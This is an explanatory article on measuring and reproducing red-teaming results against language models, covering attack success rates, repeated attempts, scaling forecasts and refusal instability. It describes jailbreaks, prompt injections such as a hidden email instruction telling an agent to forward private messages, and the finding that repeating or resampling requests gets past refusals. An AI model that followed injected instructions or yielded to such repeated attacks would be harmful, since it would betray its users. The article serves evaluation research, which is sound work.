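# How reproducible red-teaming findings are across teams, methods and reruns

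## Red-teaming findings and three ways to repeat them

Red teaming is deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer wants to prevent. People do it by hand, adjusting their requests as the system answers, or use software to do it in bulk. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces the practice to the military and cybersecurity, where a "red team" plays the adversary to find weak points in a plan or computer system. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use red-teaming results to support safety claims, such as that a new model resists attack better than the last one or that a safeguard works.

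Those claims are more credible if someone else repeats the test and gets the same result. Whether that happens depends on the kind of result and on how much of the original test the second tester keeps.

### What happens in an exercise

Most red-teaming exercises on generative AI follow four steps, according to Singh and colleagues. An organiser assembles a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then studies the evidence to fix the system and test later ones.

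An exercise that reports its result as a number needs a few more definitions. The *target* is the model or system under attack, including its settings, safeguards and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A *goal* is one harmful request that the attacker wants the target to fulfil, or one harmful outcome that the attacker wants from it. An *attempt* is one try at one goal, ending in one response or one finished conversation. A *judge* decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may be a person, a simple rule such as a keyword search, or another language model.

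*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) includes all these parts. It studied two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The attackers were automated and came from four families of attack, and the goals were 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-source toolkit ran an attacker model against each target, scored the responses and logged every attempt. After hundreds of thousands of attempts, every apparent success went through a second round of judging.

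Two types of attack recur throughout the field. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, with which a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction for an assistant to forward private messages. The user, who would be the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here after asking for a summary of the inbox.

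### One table, two success rates

The usual summary number is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. In its basic form it is a simple fraction:

ASR = number of successes ÷ number of tries counted

The difficulty is that "tries" can mean attempts or goals. Suppose a team pursues five goals and makes three attempts at each, and the judge marks a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Successes |
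|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write n for the number of goals, K for the number of attempts at each, and y(i, j) for the judge's mark on attempt j at goal i. The two rates are then:

ASR by attempts = sum of all y(i, j) ÷ (n × K) = 5 ÷ 15 = 33%

ASR by goals = goals with at least one success ÷ n = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

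Both figures are correct. The second, the rate by goals, is also called ASR at K (here ASR at 3), and it depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. When every goal gets the same number of attempts, the rate by goals is always at least as high as the rate by attempts, and the two are equal only if each goal's attempts all succeed or all fail. Chance can also change them by different amounts. If the team repeated the exercise and the single success on goal C did not recur, the rate by attempts would fall from 33% to 27%, while the rate by goals would fall from 60% to 40%.

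The two rates differ much more in real tests. Anthropic reports both for Fable 5.1 from a test of prompt injection in coding work, in which an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without the company's dedicated defences against prompt injection, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). In a smaller test, on agents that operate a computer through its screen, the ranking of two models depends on which rate is used. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, so Fable 5.1 looks safer by attempts. Opus 5 looks safer by scenarios, because all five of its failures occurred in the same scenario, while Fable 5.1's two occurred in different ones. Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, which is sensible with so few successes.

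The coding test also shows why a target's definition has to include its safeguards. When a filter for cybersecurity risks blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened with 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% therefore almost entirely measures the older model, and a tester who reached Fable 5.1 without the filter would be testing a different target under the same name.

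Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" (ASR) misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while in their account the published figures reflect a share of goals. Yet their paper opens by defining ASR as the fraction of attacks judged successful. Readers cannot safely assume either meaning when an ASR is reported without its denominator.

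### From discovery to published rates

The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which Singh and colleagues quote, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A team meets that definition by delivering a list of flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues write that red-teaming exercises traditionally gave qualitative information about which weaknesses exist and which attacks reach them, but increasingly produce success rates, which people use to compare models, safeguards and attacks.

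The trade publication VentureBeat describes prompt injection as a known risk that no one quantified for years, and contrasts this with the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The card reports separate success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguard. In one constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a system through a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

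Developers now routinely publish such numbers. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with model developers and the security company Gray Swan, which makes Shade, on a benchmark of prompt injections taken from public competitions. Anthropic cites the benchmark results for Fable 5.1.

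Anyone can also consult a public leaderboard such as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks models by how often attackers break them. Its November 2026 challenge drew 4,508 red teamers, who broke a model in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Each user message counts as one attempt, so a conversation with ten user messages counts ten times. The 2.8% is therefore not comparable with a rate that counts whole conversations.

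### Four kinds of finding

A red-teaming exercise can produce an existence finding, a rate, a ranking or a null result, and a successful repeat means something different for each.

An existence finding shows that someone can produce a particular failure. For example, a tester persuades a travel company's chatbot to disclose another customer's booking, and saves the conversation. One success is enough, and because language models vary their answers, one failed repeat does little to refute it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams often aim only to supply an "existence proof", without trying to measure anything, and they exempt such work from their criticism of ASRs. People can still disagree over whether the failure took place. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic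 denied it was a real jailbreak. Replaying the prompt cannot settle such a dispute until both sides agree on what counts as a jailbreak.

A rate measures how often the failure occurs. For example, the attack might achieve 30 of 100 goals on Model A. To reproduce that rate, a second test has to come within a margin of 30% that was set in advance. The rate also depends on the test conditions, so a repeat with twice as many attempts per goal should achieve more of the goals even if the model hasn't changed.

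A ranking orders models or attacks. Suppose the same attack achieves 30 goals against Model A and 45 against Model B. A repeat that finds 20 and 35 doesn't reproduce either rate, but it does confirm the ranking. The reverse can also happen, when the rates are sound but the order depends on the conditions. Anthropic ran two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, again without its dedicated defences. The first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, with its reasoning mode on, and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The second version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Because the order changed with the attacker, a claim that one of these models is more robust should name the attacker.

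A null result is an exercise in which the judge marked no attack as successful, such as one where two testers spend forty hours on Model A and achieve none of their ten goals. Its value depends on the testers' effort, since a month of failed attacks is stronger evidence than an hour of them. If a later attack succeeds under the same conditions, the model was vulnerable all along, but the first team's report of what it tried is still accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains a typical null claim, that the company has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak.

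A null result also depends on how the findings are judged. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic engaged Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and made over 6,500 requests on tasks that each required a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The testers obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic's reviewers found that all of them rested on help that the company's policy allows. In four of those sessions, the testers got a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the missing parts. The result is therefore null if the goal was an exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but not if the goal was an exploit by any route that used it.

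### Rerun, reimplementation and independent replication

"Reproduced" can mean at least three things. In a *rerun*, the same team repeats its attack on the same target with the same code and goals. In a *reimplementation*, another team rebuilds a published attack and tests it under matched settings. In an *independent replication*, another team tests the same claim with its own attackers, goals and judge.

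| | What stays fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Team, code, goals, attack budget, judge, target and its settings | Chance in the responses of the target, and of the attacker and judge where these are models |
| Reimplementation | The published design of the attack, and the target, goals, budget and judge as far as the second group can match them | The team, the code, and every detail that the paper leaves out |
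| Independent replication | The claim, and the target it concerns | Attackers, methods, goals, judge and, unless the claim specifies it, the attack budget |

The attack budget in the table is what the attacker may spend, in attempts, time, money, computing and access.

In an invented example, a team finds that an attack achieves 30 of 100 goals on Model A. The team reruns its code and gets 27, probably by chance, though the company that hosts the model may have changed it without notice. A second team rebuilds the attack from the paper, uses the same goals and model, and gets 12. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size, and a more likely one is that the paper omitted a detail or the team misread it. A third team tests the broader claim that Model A is easy to jailbreak, using its own testers and goals, and gets 55. So much has changed that the difference has no single obvious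 cause. If the third team had gotten close to 30, its result would have supported the claim far better than the rerun did, because the results would have agreed despite all those changes.

These activities differ in how far each reaches beyond the original data. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the underlying point with two jailbreaks that score 65% and 40% on one system. The first scored higher in the test, but calling it the better jailbreak is an inference about attacks and goals that nobody ran, much as a drug trial supports an inference about patients outside the trial. A rerun checks the observed result, but only a test with new goals and different attackers does much to test the inference.

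Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Huang and colleagues in a way that falls between the definitions. Huang and colleagues had reported that certain decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, make a model more vulnerable. The logged data was not detailed enough to reanalyse, so Chouldechova and colleagues ran the experiment again. They used the same 100 goals and Llama 2 chat models, but drew 49 responses to each goal under each of 49 settings so that they could count successes in more than one way. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, which partly contradicts the original claim.

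Developers use "rerun" more loosely than the definition here allows. Before it published the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reran an internal test in which an automated attacker seeks help with cyberattacks. It first removed two tasks, added seven, tightened the test environment and replaced one of the graders. It then tested four models on the new version, with eight runs each, so their scores can fairly be compared with one another but are not a rerun of the figures in earlier cards. OpenAI checks a new model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. If those attacks fail, that shows the new model resists them, but it does not affect the original findings about the old model.

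Fully independent replication is rarer, and the outside tests of Fable 5.1 only partly qualify. Like Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs tested the model; it sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan wrote its own tasks, including 200 questions on harmful or dual-use subjects, and its attacker obtained useful information on two of them, both dual-use. These teams used their own attackers, and Gray Swan also set its own goals. But Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs worked under contract to Anthropic, which reviewed Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks and published all three teams' results in its own system card.

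## Deciding what the attack success rate counts

A second test can confirm or contradict a published attack success rate (ASR) only if both tests measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Red teamers try a hundred goals to learn about all the requests of that kind that an attacker might make. The quantity being estimated, which statisticians call the *estimand*, is the probability of success across all those requests.

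### What fixes the estimand

In security work, a *threat model* states who the attackers are, what they want, what they can see and what resources they have. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a version for red teaming that consists of success criteria, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions. Suppose a bank wants to know how easily strangers could get customers' data out of its chatbot. The success criteria determine whether a partial account number counts as a leak. The distribution of goals describes what strangers would ask for and how often, such as how often they would want a balance rather than a home address. The conditions cover how many tries a stranger gets and whether the stranger has seen the chatbot's system prompt.

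A test only approximates some of these things, using a judge for the success criteria and a list of requests for the distribution of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that many studies go straight from a vague idea of safety to a dataset and a judge, which leaves readers to work out what the rate estimates.

Two Gray Swan tests of Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's system card show how much the success rate of prompt injection in coding depends on the test conditions. One used a fixed benchmark of attacks that people had submitted to public competitions, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time. The other used Shade, an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test's own scenarios with earlier Claude models as targets, and 9.26% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers usually don't know the details of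 the system they will face and risk detection if they keep trying. The two tests also used different scenarios, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. But a reader looking for a single success rate for prompt injection against Fable 5.1 in coding still has to choose which attacker to consider.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison and explain them by taking the drug trial further. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Even if that result holds for other patients, researchers who call the new treatment better are also judging that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects and cost might matter too.

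Now suppose the researchers had counted survivors after two years on the new treatment but after three years on the standard one. Fewer people survive three years than two under almost any treatment, so the extra year could explain the whole difference in survival. Enrolling more patients would only make the two mismatched numbers more precise. The comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, which requires that the two estimands be worth comparing.

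Their other condition is *measurement validity*, which requires each rate to measure its estimand accurately. A trial that checks everyone after three years still fails this condition if the clinic loses touch with the sickest patients in one group and records them as alive. A red-teaming comparison can fail it if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's, or if a list of "harmful" requests includes harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that a meaningful comparison requires comparable estimands, and that comparable estimands and valid measurement together are sufficient.

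Repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer that trains a new model on the questions in a benchmark. Rerunning the benchmark repeats the old procedure exactly, but the score no longer measures what it did before. Conversely, a company testing for toxic speech in Canada needs different test material in English and French, but can still compare the results if both versions apply the same definition of toxicity. An independent team with its own goals and judge can therefore measure the original estimand, even though an exact rerun may not.

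A test can also be repeatable without measuring safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Every team could apply this rule and get the same answer.

### 392 responses against one

Their main case study comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared an attack they had developed, generation exploitation, with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's decoding settings, while GCG uses optimisation to find a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

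The two figures measure different things. For each goal, GCG refined its string over 500 steps, and the model then gave one response to the final version, so the 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds. Generation exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of the 392 responses succeeds. To check this approximation, Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge choose from all the responses directly, and the rate changed only modestly.

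Even a very weak attack looks strong if it gets 392 tries at each goal. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing generation exploitation with GCG on this basis to comparing two-year survival with three-year survival. They suggest testing GCG with the strings from 392 of its 500 steps, and counting a goal as achieved if any of them works. That would match the number of responses but not the amount of computation, because GCG also has to run its optimisation. Generation exploitation might still have the higher success rate, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

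### How repetition raises the rate

The 98% comes from a short derivation. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one outcome has no influence on the next, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. At least one succeeds in every other case:

Probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

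If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that all K = 10 attempts fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.89.

The ASR at K is this probability averaged over all the goals, so it depends on how p varies between goals as well as on the average p. The three invented sets of goals in the table all have an average p of 0.2.

| Chance of success on one attempt | ASR at 1 | ASR at 3 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 50 |
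|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every goal | 20% | 49% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 40% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 20% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% for a fifth of the goals, zero for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A team that makes one attempt per goal can't tell these sets apart, but a team that makes ten gets a success rate from 20% to 89%, depending on the set. In the bottom row, extra attempts don't raise the rate because the model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the others.

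Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the experiment on decoding settings. Raising one of those settings, the *temperature*, makes a model's responses more random. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-response rate barely changed from about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. As the temperature went up, the chance of success fell for many goals, while others that had been practically impossible became slightly possible. These changes left the average almost the same, but 49 responses were enough to turn many of the slight chances into successes.

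Raising the temperature thus helped attackers who could try many times but made little difference to a single attempt. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the single-response rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

The formula suits attacks that repeat the same request. It fits less well when the attacker learns from each refusal, because later attempts may then be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

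### Asking again as a baseline

If repeating a request raises the success rate so much on its own, a new jailbreak should have to outperform repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this standard to a large study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models using 160 requests. The study tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but tried the baseline, the plain request without a jailbreak, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time.

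Chouldechova and colleagues also tried each plain request 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. That rate is higher than most of the jailbreaks achieved in the original study, where the best scored 88% (±4 points) on that model and most of the others scored below 60%.

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which pushes both figures up. The paper is also inconsistent about which model was tested, giving the 7B version in the main text and the 13B version in the appendix. Even so, the jump from 31% to 83% is too large to ignore, and it matters to anyone rebuilding an attack from its paper. A team that matches a published ASR at 50 may have reproduced the effect of 50 tries and learned little about the attack itself, unless it also runs the plain requests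 50 times.

### Choosing the best attack after the fact

"Best" can also mean two different things. Suppose a team tries two jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts into which any request can be inserted, on five goals. Template 1 works on goals A and B, Template 2 works on goals C and D, and neither works on E. The ASR is 80% if a goal counts as achieved when either template works, but 40% if the team reports its best single template. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the label "Top-1" for both calculations.

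A team that reports its best template also has to say which goals it used to pick that template. If 50 templates each have a 20% chance of working on any goal, and a team tries them all on the same 20 goals, there is about an 80% chance that at least one scores 40% or more by luck. If the team publishes that score, a second team that tries the winning template on new goals should expect about 20%. Neither team has made a mistake in its testing. The published score is higher because the team picked the template for its results on those 20 goals, while the second score estimates how well the template works on new ones.

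Chouldechova and colleagues raise a similar objection to comparisons between types of harm. A model may score worse on adult content than on hate speech because the adult-content requests were easier to get past the model. They liken this to comparing scores from a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Comparing the rates would make sense if both sets of requests reflected what real users ask, since the rates would then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in use.

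### Predicting success with more attempts

Testers can rarely make thousands of attempts at every goal, so they want to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts from the first hundred or so. Using a single value of p predicts it poorly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the formula above would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. Unequal difficulty would produce this shortfall, because attacks on the easy cases succeed early and the later attempts go to cases where attacks rarely or never succeed.

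*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes, Price and colleagues, studied an attack that makes a random change to the request at every attempt. The results roughly followed this curve, in which N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

−log(ASR at N) = a × N^(−b)

This is a *power law*, which appears as a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. A team can measure the start of the line and extend it, as Hughes and colleagues did to forecast results from a tenth of the attempts. For some models, including GPT-4o, success seemed to grow slightly faster than the line. As a rough example, a power law drawn through the Opus 4.5 figures for one and ten attempts predicts 68% at 100 attempts, much closer to the reported 63% than the 99% predicted with a single p. However, this example uses only three points, and they come from a different kind of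 attack.

Power laws of this kind can arise simply from averaging over goals of unequal difficulty. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) calls this well established and cites several earlier papers, including work from 2025 by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues. Later forecasts therefore model the spread of difficulty directly. Feng and colleagues (2026) describe it with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The predicted rate is then:

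ASR at N = 1 − B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β)

B is the beta function, and α and β set the shape of the distribution. With α = 1 and β = 4, the average chance of success is 0.2 and the formula simplifies to N ÷ (N + 4). That gives 20% at one attempt, 71% at ten and 96% at 100.

This method fitted poorly when *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied it to its own jailbreak tests, which stopped at 100 attempts per goal. Many goals never succeeded, so the analysis needed an extra group of goals with no chance of success. The success rates of the remaining goals didn't follow a beta distribution either, because some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded rarely. A hundred attempts also can't separate impossible goals from hard ones. A goal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 90% probability of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but a 63% probability of succeeding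 at least once in 1,000.

*Escaping Alignment* disputes that success follows a clean power law. Halder and colleagues (2026) reported that growth switches to a faster, exponential form when N is large. *Escaping Alignment* suggests a simpler explanation, that the switch comes from using a limited list of goals. Any such list has a hardest achievable goal, and once the attacker has enough attempts to achieve it, the remaining failures disappear quickly. A longer list would probably contain harder goals and delay the switch. Until researchers settle this, a forecast for 1,000 attempts is weaker evidence than a measurement at 1,000, and a ranking shouldn't mix the two.

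### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now publish rates for several values of K. On Gray Swan's benchmark of competition attacks, which spans coding, tool use and computer use, Anthropic reports these figures, without its dedicated defences against prompt injection:

| Model | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
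| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The three models rank in the same order at each of these values of K. However, the top row is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, and in one of those five, Opus 4.8 was answering in place of Fable 5.1.

These rates are hard to compare with those in earlier cards. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report for this card, which changed the distribution of goals and the attacks. The May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 used a different Gray Swan benchmark and gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

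A high K can also hide differences between models. With the reasoning mode off in both models, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 84.94% of attempts against Opus 5 and 40.30% against Claude Sonnet 5. But within 200 attempts it broke both models in all 40 coding scenarios, so both have an ASR of 100% at K = 200.

The apparent value of a safeguard also depends on whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's dedicated defences include probes, which inspect material before the model acts on it. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would stop most single attacks, but they would seldom stop an attacker with 200 tries and Shade's training. Safeguards had a larger effect at 200 attempts on the earlier Opus 4.6, lowering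 the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, according to VentureBeat.

Other developers disclosed less in mid-2026. VentureBeat compared their safety documents and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single prompt-injection score, from a test of known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services). Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. As the three invented sets of goals show, readers can't work out a curve from a single score, so they can't compare OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's at ten or 100 attempts.

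### Discovery or measurement

Many red teamers could answer that they never meant to measure anything. Their job is to find failures before an attacker does, which calls for different methods from measurement. A tester who notices a promising weakness should pursue it for the rest of the day, even if that means 300 attempts at one goal and three at the next. A fixed list of goals with ten attempts each would make the results easier to compare, but might miss the worst flaw. Chouldechova and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Anthropic described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that could precede automated, quantitative tests. They accept this approach for exercises that aim only to find failures.

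The reply fully defends findings that a flaw exists. A leak from the bank's chatbot needs fixing whether it took one attempt or 1,000. Proving the leak requires agreement on what counts as one, but not a distribution of goals.

Finding real flaws in two models isn't enough to rank them. Suppose the same testers find 12 flaws in Model A and four in Model B. They may have spent three days on A and one on B, or started with A because they already knew how it behaved. All 16 flaws are real, but saying that B is safer means comparing rates, even if nobody has written down a denominator. That claim has to meet both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions, whatever the exercise was originally for.

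Attacks discovered in red teaming can later be used for measurement, with some care. Gray Swan turned its competition entries into a benchmark by removing duplicates, selecting 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models, and running them against each model under test. A model that was a target in the competitions usually scores worse than one that was not, because it faces attacks that people tailored to it. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not competition targets. Those results estimate how well attacks developed on other models carry over to a new one, and an attacker who worked directly on the new model might do considerably better.

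## Rerunning the same attack on the same model

A rerun can give a different result even when the team changes nothing, because a language model's output is partly random and the company that hosts the model can change it between tests.

### Why identical input gives different responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The temperature setting changes these probabilities. Suppose a response to a harmful request can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 84% and 16%. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the response should never change, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes.

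The draws come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called a *seed*. Reusing the seed repeats the draws, so even a response at a high temperature should come back unchanged, but sometimes it doesn't. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that in thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service, the responses occasionally diverged at a small number of token positions. One different token can change everything after it, because the model continues from what it has already written. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeatable output, and Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that longer responses generally repeat less reliably.

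The remaining variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how this affects language models. A server groups requests from different users into batches whose size depends on traffic. The chips add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different totals at busy and quiet times.

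When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one ranks first. The same prompt may therefore produce different text alone and in a batch, even at temperature zero, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Changing server load is the main reason that hosted models give varying output, according to a 2025 paper from the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on individual tokens was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that rounding is less likely to change a refusal when the model gives its tokens a probability near 1.

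Testers who run an open model on their own machines can remove this source of variation with software whose results don't depend on the batch, a property that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls batch invariance. Customers of a hosted model have less control and sometimes can't even set the temperature. For example, OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, ignores any temperature a user requests for Claude Opus 4.7.

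### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much this randomness affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if its responses don't all get the same label.

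| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Across all 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

The last column is higher partly because a set of 20 responses is more likely to include a mismatch than a set of five. Many flips are also mild, going only to or from partial compliance. The average across all 20 responses falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as full compliance.

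Larsen also measured how often a single response's label matches the most common label across many responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the most common label among all 20 in 92.5% of cases. When temperature was fixed, agreement with the most common label among five responses ranged from 98.7% at 0 to 90.3% at 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the 20 or five used to determine the most common label.

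The most common label is also a poor standard for security, because an attacker can repeat a request that was refused. A request that succeeds three times in 20 is labeled a refusal, and a single test that finds a refusal counts as agreeing with that label. At least one response fully complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, and Larsen estimates that the median one of these would take about two tries to produce full compliance.

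Some of the flips come from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. The same happened with only one of 643 such sets from Llama. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were partly random. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the first on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the flip rate for the two models involved fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The judge didn't necessarily cause that difference, because responses that two judges label differently are often borderline.

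Stability also depends on which requests are tested. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. On Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set without copyright requests would probably have looked much more stable.

It is unclear how well the results apply to the largest models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure payment. Among 15 OpenAI models, the newer and larger ones generally gave more consistent answers. But a large, recent model can still be inconsistent. Among four current models, Claude Opus 5's answers varied about nine times as much as those of the next most variable model. Refusals may also follow a different pattern from choices about gambles. Larsen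 used requests without jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that makes refusal less certain could also make a model's responses less consistent.

### A steady rate from an unsteady list

Take one goal on which an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.3. Two runs agree if both succeed or both fail:

Probability of agreement = 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58

If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, two independent runs will give opposite results 42% of the time, even though neither the model nor the attack has changed. A team that reran a single success would see it fail in 70% of reruns.

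Across many such goals, chance largely averages out, so the success rate is reproducible even though the list of goals that succeeded is not. With 100 independent goals, each with p = 0.3, the team should expect about 30 successes in each run, and about two-thirds of runs would have between 25 and 35. On average, only nine goals would succeed in both runs, while 21 would succeed only in the first and 21 only in the second.

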